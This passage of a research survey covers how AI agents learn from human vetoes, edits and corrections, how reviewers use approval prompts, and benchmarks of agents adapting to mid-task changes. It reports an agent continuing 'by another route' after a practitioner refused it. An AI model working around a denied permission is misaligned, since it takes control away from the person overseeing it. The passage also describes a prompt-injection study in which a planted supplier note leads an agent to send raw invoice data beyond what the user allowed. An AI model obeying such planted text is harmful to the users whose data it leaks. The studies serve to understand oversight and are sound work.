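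The same reasoning applies to the order deletion if the prompt has an edit button. A reviewer who wanted to spare the disputed orders would usually edit the command, so suppose they veto it only 15% of the time. A reviewer who wanted the orders archived, or the job run at a quieter hour, couldn't get that by editing the command, so they would still veto it 95% of the time. The likelihoods of a veto are now in the ratio 0.05 : 0.15 : 0.95 : 0.95, which gives new probabilities of about 0.02, 0.07, 0.45 and 0.45. Adding the edit button raises the information from a veto from 0.32 to 0.56 bits, because the reviewer could have edited the command and didn't.

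But the agent could be wrong about whether the reviewer had an edit button, since a developer can turn editing off for some tools. If it wrongly assumed that the reviewer could have edited the deletion, it would put the probability that the disputed orders were the reason for a veto at 7%, when it should be 33%. The harness records which replies it offered, so a developer could add that list to the message the model receives after a refusal.

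A reviewer may also never consider using one of the available buttons. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who picks the kind of feedback at random, and a robot that assumes the choice was deliberate. The robot formed badly wrong beliefs and behaved worse as a result. When the person chose with even moderate care, misjudging how careful they were mattered much less. The researchers conclude that a robot should drop the assumption when it has signs that the person isn't choosing deliberately. A reviewer who presses "no" out of habit would be an example.

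*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies such mistakes more generally. In its example, a shop sells a cheap pack of peanuts and an expensive one in flashy packaging. A shopper notices only the expensive pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs would infer that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

One study simulated a person giving demonstrations to a robot that learns from them, in four grids with lava. It varied which demonstrations the person could give and which ones the robot believed they could give, then measured regret, the reward lost because the robot assumed the wrong set. Most mistakes did no harm, and the median regret was zero for every type of mistake, but the means differed a great deal. When the robot's assumed set included everything the person could do plus a better option they didn't have,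 the mean regret was 0.23. An agent makes this kind of mistake when it wrongly assumes the reviewer has an edit button. In the worst type, the robot also left out some of the person's real options. The mean regret was then 2.06, and the largest single value was 24.7.

The worst type is so harmful because the person's choice can be the worst of the options the robot assumes were available. In one case, the person could choose only between two poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter routes with less lava had been available, so it concluded that the person preferred a long route through lava.

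Something similar could happen to the shop's agent. Suppose the storage is about to run out, and the reviewer approves the deletion because the only other option they see is to let the shop go offline. An agent that believes the choice was between deleting and archiving the records would infer that the reviewer prefers them gone.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming the person has too many options rather than too few. That makes the worst type of mistake less likely, and assuming extra options even helped slightly on average when the best option was one the person really had. The advice is based on toy grids and mostly randomly generated choice sets. Following it also doesn't make the mistake about the edit button harmless, but an agent can avoid that mistake more directly by asking the reviewer what was wrong.

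### Corrections about something the agent does not represent

An agent can know exactly which options the reviewer had and still misread a correction if it has no concept of what the reviewer cares about. Robotics researchers encountered this problem when people pushed robot arms to correct them.

Robots traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. The arm gave way and then returned to its original path, so a person who wanted it lower had to keep pushing. In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated the push as evidence about what the robot should be doing. Their robot has a list of features, such as the height of a mug above the table, and a weight for each. When someone pushes the arm, the robot works out the path they seem to want and adjusts its weights during the task:

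new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

The number α sets the size of the step. If the corrected path stays farther from the person than the planned one, the robot gives more weight to distance from people and plans the rest of the movement accordingly.

Ten people tried this on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, keeping it close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. They used less force and spent less time correcting the arm than with the traditional method, and the robot did the tasks better. They also rated whether the robot understood by the end how they wanted the task done, giving the learning robot an average of 5.1 on a seven-point scale and the traditional one 1.7. They didn't find the learning robot any easier to predict. The researchers had told the robot which two features mattered in each task, so it didn't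 have to identify them from the pushes.

Bajcsy and colleagues learned from the push itself, not from its timing. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, use both. They assume that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting worse just before they stepped in, either steadily or after an initial improvement, and they derive comparisons between earlier and later moments from this assumption. On 876 corrections from 120 people, the change a person made was particularly useful for inferring their goal, while the behaviour leading up to it was useful for predicting when people would intervene. A method that combined the two did well at both. At an approval point, the harness chooses when to pause, so the agent loses most of the information in the timing, which is available only when a user interrupts a run unprompted.

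A push can also change more than the person intended. Someone who lowers the arm may tilt the cup by accident. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a later study of the same problem, warns that a robot that treats every aspect of a correction as deliberate will learn things the person never meant and must then undo. It proposes that the robot learn about only one aspect of the task from each correction, which seemed to help most when the person had several things to change. Edits to a command can have the same problem. A reviewer who retypes the deletion command to exclude disputed orders might also accidentally change the cut-off date by a day.

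A push is harder to learn from when it concerns something the robot doesn't track. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that tracks a cup's distance from the table but not its angle. When a person turns the cup upright, its height also changes a little. The robot can interpret the push only as a preference about height, so it changes the height on later movements, and the cup is still tilted.

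Their remedy is for the robot to estimate how well it can explain each correction. It compares the push it felt, u, with the gentlest push, u*, that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about:

confidence = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of directions a person can push in, and λ sets how much the robot assumes people care about saving effort. If someone pushes straight down and the cup moves closer to the table, the two pushes are nearly equal and confidence is high. If they push mostly sideways and the cup happens to come down, the push was a wasteful way to lower it, so they were probably trying to do something else. The robot then scales down its update, and at the lowest confidence it learns nothing from the push.

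Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the cautious method led to significantly less regret than the ordinary one. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did equally well. The cautious method kept the robot from learning something false, but the robot still didn't learn to keep the cup upright.

The method can also fail to detect that the robot lacks a relevant feature. In another experiment, Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate a movement that kept a cup of coffee away from their own body. The robot had no feature for distance from the body, but it had one for distance from a laptop. Some of the demonstrated paths happened to avoid both, and the robot concluded from one of them, with high confidence, that the person cared about distance from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect such mistakes to become more common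 as robots can represent more hypotheses, because a wrong one will more often fit the feedback. Only more varied feedback would then expose the error.

This is a serious concern for agents built on language models. A model can represent almost anything people write about, so it will rarely lack the concept of a disputed order, but it may well lack the information that a particular order is under dispute. Suppose the orders table has no `disputed` column, and the reviewer edits the command by adding `AND id NOT IN (1041, 1187, 1320)`. The edit identifies three orders out of thousands, which takes many bits, but it doesn't give the reason. If all three are large orders, the agent could plausibly conclude that the reviewer wants to keep large orders. The reviewer could prevent this mistake by adding, "Those three are under dispute."

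*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a robotics system that uses language in this way. A language model uses a typed correction to change the robot's list of features. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it can add distance from the laptop, broaden that feature to cover all electronics, and drop an irrelevant one about a bowl. The robot then learns each feature's weight from demonstrations, since these show how strongly the person cares about it.

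The researchers tested FLEX in seven simulated situations that called for different combinations of these changes, scoring the robot from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A system that could only add features scored 1.00 when only an addition was needed, but 0.59 when it should have broadened an existing feature. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list in one step gave erratic results, from 0.64 to 0.99. In a study with 12 people who typed their own corrections, participants rated FLEX significantly higher than both comparison systems on how well it understood their intent.

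FLEX relies on the language model's common sense to work out what a correction is about, and its developers say this fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. A current model might guess better than GPT-4o, the 2024 model they used, but it still couldn't use common sense to work out a fact that only the reviewer knows.

FLEX also ignores any information about degree in a correction. From "stay even further away from the laptop", it learns only that the laptop matters. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) suggests that people can convey degree by where they place a correction. If someone moves the robot's arm, or an object in the scene, until the arrangement is only just acceptable, they reveal how much the preference matters to them relative to the effort of moving it. A reviewer can similarly convey degree by editing a number. Changing the cut-off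 for deleted orders from two years to seven gives the agent a usable figure, unlike "keep the more recent ones".

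## How do reviewers use the replies they have?

An edit tells an agent more than a veto does, but reviewers of single actions mostly just approve them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and reject 3%, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. An earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts.

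Most of the commands a coding agent proposes are harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve those, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. How reviewers respond to dangerous commands is more useful to know.

### The planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

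This decline is known as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve as the prompts keep coming. With a sample this large, chance would move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way, but it's hard to say how well the result carries over to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a command that would wreck a disposable environment is less alarming than one aimed at a live database. But knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful than usual. Because each tester saw only one planted command, the study also can't show that any individual became less attentive. The testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

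Anthropic also had a reason to publish these numbers, because it was about to replace most prompts with an automated check by default and the study supported the change. Its earlier post had conceded that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The blogger Simon Willison agreed that asking people to click OK every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the planted commands.

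*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. One practitioner had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. In separate interviews reported in *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), a developer said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

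Reviewers who pay attention can still lack the information they need to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

### What a click is worth

The approval rates put a ceiling on how much an agent can learn from a click. For a reply with two options, the average information is at most the entropy:

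H(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of refusals. For permission prompts, p is 0.03:

H(0.03) ≈ 0.152 + 0.043 ≈ 0.19 bits

For plans, p is 0.39:

H(0.39) ≈ 0.530 + 0.435 ≈ 0.96 bits

A yes or no to a plan can therefore carry almost a full bit, about as much as five permission prompts together.

Both figures are upper bounds, because entropy measures only how unpredictable the clicks are. A reviewer who pressed "no" at random 3% of the time would also produce 0.19 bits of entropy per click, but the agent would learn nothing about its actions. To find what a click reveals about the action, subtract the unpredictability that would remain if the action were already known:

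information = H(reply) − H(reply | action)

If the reviewer doesn't read the prompt, the two terms are equal and the result is zero. This is an extreme case of the errors that reduce a channel's capacity.

The testers' results give a rough idea of how far below the ceiling a real click might fall. Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous, and that reviewers refuse 13.6% of the dangerous commands and 3% of the others. Of these numbers, the tester study measured only the 13.6%, and the other two are assumptions. After an approval, the probability that the command was dangerous falls from 1% to 0.9%. After a refusal, it rises to 4.4%. On average, a click carries about 0.0015 bits about whether the command is dangerous, less than a hundredth of the ceiling. A click may also carry information about other things, such as how the user likes the work done, but an approval is very weak evidence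 that the command is safe.

### Why people reject more plans

People may reject plans more often than permission prompts partly because they can answer a plan in words. Plans and permission prompts differ in too many other ways for Anthropic's figures to confirm this.

A plan covers a whole task, so more depends on it than on a single command, and it contains more decisions to object to. If a reviewer had a 3% chance of objecting to each decision, independently of the others, and rejected any plan with at least one decision they objected to, they would reject about 39% of plans with 16 decisions (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). This would be true even if they reviewed plans no more carefully than commands.

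Plans also come up less often than permission prompts. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. Little is lost when a reviewer rejects a plan, because the agent hasn't started the work and can write another plan. A plan usually explains what the agent intends to do, whereas a permission prompt may show only a command.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of information alone. All 80 volunteers could only approve or deny, and each saw one of four versions of the approval prompt. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in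 the request itself looks wrong.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

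Reviewers refused about 31 percentage points more of the harmful requests when they had the fullest version, even though the two buttons were the same. Most of the gain came from adding information. The further gain from rearranging it could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each version. Participants had more reason to be suspicious than someone working with a coding agent all day, because half of the requests were harmful. They also had less time to get tired, because each person answered only 12.

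People don't always read plans closely, either. Six of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Felder and colleagues also cite a deployment of HULA, an earlier coding system, in which engineers approved 82% of the plans. Plan review therefore doesn't always lead to a rejection rate near 39%.

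### Avoiding the prompt altogether

The 97% covers only prompts people still see. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any command that starts with `python` or `node`, which in practice permits almost anything. About 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

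The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This fits Wang and colleagues' earlier argument that permissions widen over time, for which they gave no figures. But it doesn't show that any one user's permissions widened, because the set of active users may also have changed.

More experienced users also seem more likely to let an agent run without manual approval. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

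People outside the software industry may use standing rules quite differently. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 of them choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They mostly chose to put the decision off, setting 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and only 10 to "allow".

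Participants then supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One was reading recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget. When participants reviewed one of these seven actions because of an "ask" rule, they approved it 66.8% of the time. A comparison group that had set no rules and reviewed every action approved 40.3%.

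Part of the gap arises because anyone who had chosen "never" for a kind of action didn't see prompts about it, so the people who did were probably more permissive. But that can't explain all of it, because 60% of the overreaching actions in the group with rules went ahead even when the count includes actions that the rules allowed or blocked automatically. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel that they had already been careful, though Yan didn't test this.

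The groups weren't fully random, because Yan recruited some later participants only for the group with rules. Some approvals also may not have been mistakes, because Yan counted an action as overreach if the task hadn't called for it, even if the user would have been glad of it. Under their rules, 31 participants were asked whether to allow a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and all of them approved it.

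### Correcting the agent afterwards

Users often correct coding agents, but mostly outside approval points. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to log their work publicly. A turn starts with a message from the user and ends when the agent finishes or the user stops it. In the September 2026 version of the data, Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in about 46%. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in about 3%.

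Baumann and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pushback:

- A correction supplies missing information or changes the direction, as in "actually the API uses POST not GET".
- A rejection refuses or reverses the work without explaining what was wrong, as in "undo that".
- A failure report tells the agent that something doesn't work, as in "the tests are failing".

The agent can learn very different amounts from a correction, a rejection and a failure report. A correction is close to a redirection, while a rejection is a veto given after the work is done. A failure report gives the agent evidence of a problem, but the agent has to find the cause itself.

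The labels are too unreliable for a precise split between the three. A language model assigned them, and its labels matched the human ones on 67 of 100 test messages. For whether a message was pushback at all, they matched on 79, so even the 46% is approximate. Pushback also includes cases where users changed their minds, which isn't the agent's fault. On the other hand, developers who gave up on a session and discarded the work often left no log, so the data probably miss some of the worst sessions.

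Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user wanted to change the requirements. So about a third of interruptions gave the agent useful information as well as an order to stop.

In the same data, interruptions rise with experience, from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong, which would fit the rise in automatic approval. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, or because they have turned the prompts off and have few other ways to say no during a run.

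Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, while Baumann and colleagues found the opposite. The two studies covered different users over different months, and they may not have counted the same thing. Baumann and colleagues counted a question when the agent used a dedicated question tool, while Anthropic had Claude classify why the agent stopped.

Users step in unusually often when the agent presents a plan. In SWE-chat, the tool call that hands a plan to the user makes up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. This fits the 39% rejection rate, although the two findings may overlap. Claude Code stops when a user refuses without commenting, so some of the interruptions may be rejected plans.

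A user can approve nearly every command and still correct half of the results. Letting the agent make a change, looking at it and then asking for another often makes sense when the code is under version control. One developer interviewed by Felder and colleagues spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Even so, waiting until the end can waste time. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate points cut the time to finish a task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Checking only at the end would also be too late to prevent a deletion like the online shop's.

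### Editing, overriding and commenting

Controlled studies can show what people do when they can reply with more than yes or no at the approval point. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. About half could add, delete, rewrite or split the steps of the agent's plan, while the rest could not change it. Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws.

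Editing lowered the average quality of the correct plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale, depending on the task and group. It clearly improved only one flawed plan, which put two currency exchanges into a single step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so without an edit it always missed one of the exchanges. Among people who could edit, the success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%.

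Few people noticed the flaws. When He and colleagues asked participants who couldn't edit the plans whether they trusted the flawed ones to produce a correct outcome, only 3% to 21% said no, depending on the task and group. Participants who could edit weren't significantly better at telling good plans from bad. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than current agents use. A better model would make fewer mistakes for people to fix, but people could still spoil a good plan. The study may also have encouraged unnecessary changes, since it trained participants to edit and paid a small bonus for good plans.

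Separately, about half of the participants could step in while the agent carried out the plan. This helped most with planning a trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate was 22% to 23% among people who could step in and 3% to 6% among those who couldn't. The plan was correct, so reviewing it beforehand couldn't have prevented the mistake.

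These participants could approve an action, comment on it or override it with one of their own. They overrode actions 445 times and gave written feedback 254 times, 163 of them after the action had run. By contrast, developers in a study by Felder and colleagues commented far more often than they edited. Each of the 16 developers planned one feature with the normal plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and another with WAYPOINT, a tool that highlights a plan's assumptions and decisions and lets the reviewer respond to each part. In WAYPOINT, they left 56 comments and made two direct edits to the text.

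Effort may explain the difference. People in the first study overrode an action by choosing from a short list and filling in a form. Developers in WAYPOINT had to write technical instructions for a codebase they had never seen in order to edit a plan. In a comment, they could describe what they wanted and let the agent work out which parts of the plan to change. If so, reviewers would use an edit button more on a short command than on a long plan, although neither study tested this directly.

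WAYPOINT also changed what developers wrote about. They raised 83 individual points with WAYPOINT and 54 with the normal plan mode. They asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with 6, and corrected or added required behaviour 15 times, compared with 7. They made 7 requests about how the plan was presented, compared with 12. Reviewing and revising, including the agent's time, took an average of 18.0 minutes with WAYPOINT and 8.2 with the normal plan mode, although the number of revision rounds was the same.

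Felder and colleagues then had the agents carry out every accepted plan and checked whether the agents followed the developers' requests. They followed 31 of 33 requests from the WAYPOINT plans and 11 of 18 from the others. The comments may not fully explain the difference, because WAYPOINT also instructed the agent to check each criterion and record the evidence. The developers were more willing to let the agent carry out the WAYPOINT plan on its own, but despite the extra reviewing, they scored no better on a quiz testing their understanding of the code and the plan they had just approved.

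## Can agents change course when corrected part-way through a task?

An agent has often done part of the job based on its earlier understanding of the task by the time a reviewer explains an objection. Current agents react sensibly to most corrections at first, but often fail to apply them fully in the finished work.

Suppose the online shop's agent has counted the old orders, emailed the staff that the records will be gone by tomorrow, and asked for permission to delete them. The reviewer replies, "Archive them instead." The agent has to recognize that the reviewer has changed the goal, not just refused one command. It then has to work out which finished steps no longer fit. The count is still right, but the email is now wrong, so the agent should send a correction before it plans and carries out the archiving.

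An agent can take in a correction and still miss one of these steps. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University on a map website. Partway through, the user adds that the trip starts at Randyland, an art museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the starting point, recalculated the route and then answered.

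### Messages that change the request

The map task comes from InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on five websites, including a shop and a forum. Zou and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to split each task into an opening request and a later message, and checked both by hand. The later message can be an addition that supplies a missing detail, a revision that corrects a mistake, or a retraction that drops an unnecessary condition. Together, the two messages mean the same as the original task, so software can check the agent's result against the original answer.

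Each of six models first worked from only the opening request. The researchers then replayed that run, inserted the message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue. For comparison, they scored the run without the message against the same final goal.

Success rose quickly over about ten actions after the message and then levelled off, so an agent that hadn't adapted by then seldom did so later. For additions, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 50% after 10 actions and 55% after 30, while Mistral Large 3 ended at about 23% (22% by the task counts behind the table below).

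The table gives the share of tasks each model completed with the message and, in brackets, without it.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
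| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

Revisions made the most difference, because an agent that never learns of a mistake in the request is unlikely to reach the right answer. Retractions made the least difference. Zou and colleagues had meant every message to be necessary, but Opus 4.5 completed 30% of the retraction tasks without seeing the message, so either many of the extra conditions didn't affect the answer or the agent overlooked them.

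The agents in the comparison runs never received the missing information, so the gap shows how much the message helped, but not how much worse the agents did because it came late. Opus 4.5 might have failed some of the same tasks even with the full request from the start.

Additions changed the average number of actions by less than one for every model. But they made the models write more, from 38 extra tokens (word fragments) per task for Qwen3 to 1,699 for Haiku 4.5. Much of Haiku's extra text came from tasks it failed both with and without the message, where it wrote about 2,600 more tokens.

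Agents occasionally succeeded without the message but failed with it. For each model, this happened in one to five of the 165 tasks for additions, at most two for revisions, and five to ten for retractions. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since an agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on another. In its four such cases with additions, Sonnet 4.5 also took about 22 more actions and wrote over 8,500 more tokens before failing.

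In a separate test, the agents received up to three messages per task, each containing information they needed. Opus 4.5 completed 5% of the tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. DeepSeek-V3.1 did no better with three messages than with two, and Mistral Large 3 reached only 14%. Zou and colleagues also report that weaker models handle late messages worse, but their timing table repeats whole rows of figures for different models, so that comparison is unreliable.

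By design, none of the messages in InterruptBench invalidates progress the agent has already made. The Randyland message comes close to doing so, because the agent had to calculate the route again, but that took only a few clicks. Changing course is harder for a shop agent that has already emailed the staff or deleted the orders.

### When finished work has to be undone

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study corrections that contradict something the agent has already done. They sort actions into four classes by what it would take to undo them:

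- An idempotent action changes nothing outside the agent, so there is nothing to undo. Reading a file is an example.
- A reversible action has an exact opposite. The agent can delete a file it has just created.
- A compensable action has no exact opposite, but the agent can make up for it. It can send a correction after an email, or cancel a ticket and pay the fee.
- An irreversible action has no acceptable remedy. Their examples include deleting unique data without a backup.

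In the shop, counting the orders is idempotent and emailing the staff is compensable. Deleting the orders without a backup is irreversible, so if the reviewer then says "archive them instead", no agent can comply. *SWE-Shift* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks that change midway, includes only changes after which the agent can still finish, so it doesn't cover cases like this.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that the reversibility of an agent's actions limits its flexibility. This follows almost directly from their definitions. In practice, a better model can't bring back a deleted table, but a developer can make the deletion reversible by having the tool save a copy first. An approval point before the deletion also lets the agent change course easily, though the correction can still come too late for actions the reviewer approved earlier.

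The paper also proposes a rule for how far back an agent should go. It divides the cost of changing course into two parts:

cost of changing course = cost of repairs + cost of abandoned work

The agent finds its earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new goal and returns to the point just before it. It undoes or makes up for everything since then as far as it can, and plans again from there. This takes it back far enough to address the conflict while keeping the good work done earlier. Zhai and colleagues prove that this minimizes the total cost if the cost always rises as the agent goes further back.

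The proof covers only agents that rewind to a single point. An agent could sometimes do better by correcting its email to the staff and keeping everything it did afterwards. The rule also relies on a language model to judge which actions conflict with the new goal, and an agent can get this wrong, as the agent on the map website did.

They tested the rule on three simulated jobs: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. The user's change usually arrived just after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, and contradicted that action. For example, an agent had just sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue. An AI judge scored the result from 1 to 5, looking at the emails and bookings as well as the agent's account.

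| How the agent handled the change | Quality, DeepSeek-V3 | Quality, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Finished steps discarded, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew about it from the start | 3.79 | 3.74 | 0 |
| Undid everything and restarted | 3.17 | 2.48 | 11.4 |
| Went back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 2.07 | 0.8 |
| Added it to the instructions and carried on | 2.78 | 1.88 | 0 |
| Ignored it | 1.99 | 2.08 | 0 |

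With DeepSeek-V3, going back to the earliest conflict worked about as well as restarting and wasted far fewer steps, partly because the change usually came when the agent had only one step to undo. With Claude Haiku 4.5, going back to the earliest conflict did no better than ignoring the change. Yet Haiku did almost as well as DeepSeek-V3 when it knew about the change from the start, so its difficulty was in recovering from a change partway through.

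The benefit of going back also depended on the kind of change. When the user only added a requirement, such as another group of guests, DeepSeek-V3 scored 3.63 by carrying on and 3.60 by going back. When the user tightened a requirement, for example by capping the budget, it scored 1.92 by carrying on and 2.72 by going back. The agent may already have spent more than the new budget allows, and it would then have to undo some of that spending to meet the limit.

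### Results on newer models

The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 181 web tasks whose goals change along the way. The models fully completed 28% to 43% of the tasks. On average they met 60% to 74% of the individual requirements, so many of the failures were partial.

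Some of the changes depend on what the agent finds. A user who asked for a daytime flight might add that an overnight one is acceptable if daytime flights cost over $150 more. The agent then has to compare prices to know whether an overnight flight is acceptable. In one failed run, an agent correctly concluded that a cheaper option had become acceptable but still chose the more expensive one.

Zhang and colleagues deliver each change when the agent reaches a particular stage, such as seeing the first search results. They argue that if changes arrive at a fixed percentage of the way through a task, like the 60% in InterruptBench, different agents will be at different stages. On a sample of tasks, the first change came 57% of the way through on average, but for 70% of those tasks, its position varied by more than 20 percentage points between agents.

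An AI judge found that the agent's next few actions fitted the new goal after 67% to 69% of the changes. This early reaction only weakly predicted the outcome. Agents that reacted well met 59% to 72% of the new requirements, depending on the model, while those that reacted badly still met 47% to 70%. The judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also one of the models tested and had the highest completion rate, so small differences between the models mean little.

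Unlike InterruptBench, the study also compares giving an agent every requirement at the start with giving them in stages. Zhang and colleagues ran each model once each way on 30 tasks in which the user only adds requirements. Staging the requirements improved results in 32% of cases, worsened them in 28% and made no difference in 40%. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse with staged requirements, while GPT-6.1 Sol did better. Receiving a request in pieces sometimes led an agent through useful intermediate steps, and sometimes made it redo work until it ran out of actions.

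A harness may help by restating the whole goal after each change. When Zhang and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the share of requirements the agent met rose from 65% to 72%, and the number of actions per task fell from 50 to about 45. Clearing the agent's history made almost no difference to quality, and resetting the browser lowered the share to 59% because the agent lost its progress. In the shop, the harness could replace the original request and the reviewer's reply with a single instruction to free storage by archiving old orders. A poor restatement could drop a constraint, so it would be sensible to keep the reviewer's own words as well.

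Coding agents' performance seems to drop more when requirements arrive late. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two versions of 75 programming tasks. In one, the agent received complete instructions. In the other, a language model played a terse, demanding developer, a type of user common in SWE-chat's recorded sessions. This simulated user began with a vague request, inspected the agent's code, and added or corrected requirements one at a time.

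Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51% of the tasks with complete instructions and 27% with the simulated user. GPT-5.5 fell from 48% to 25%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 21% to 19%. The interactive version also cost more, averaging $11.80 per task for Opus 4.8, up from $5.09. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also found substantial drops across model families when users revealed or changed what they wanted during a conversation.

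Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of the failed runs. About a third of the labels were for forgetting a requirement the user had given earlier, and another third were for ordinary programming mistakes on requirements the agent had understood. About 14% were for misunderstandings. About 12% were for requirements the simulated user had never mentioned, so the agent wasn't at fault.

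Late corrections may explain only part of the drop. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a simpler simulated user that gave the requirements more readily. With this user, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each solved 29% of the tasks, up from 23% and 25% with the demanding user but far below the roughly 50% they solved with written instructions. The agents still had to get the requirements through conversation, and the simulated user could leave some out.

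### How well simulated users stand in for real ones

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, tested how closely simulated users resemble real ones. They took 89 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents and had several simulators write the developer's next reply at each point. An AI judge scored each reply from 0 to 100 for similarity to the developer's actual reply. Kim and colleagues' own simulator scored 53, and the one from SWE-INTERACT scored 35. When the simulators had to write three replies in a row, the scores fell to 45 and 31.

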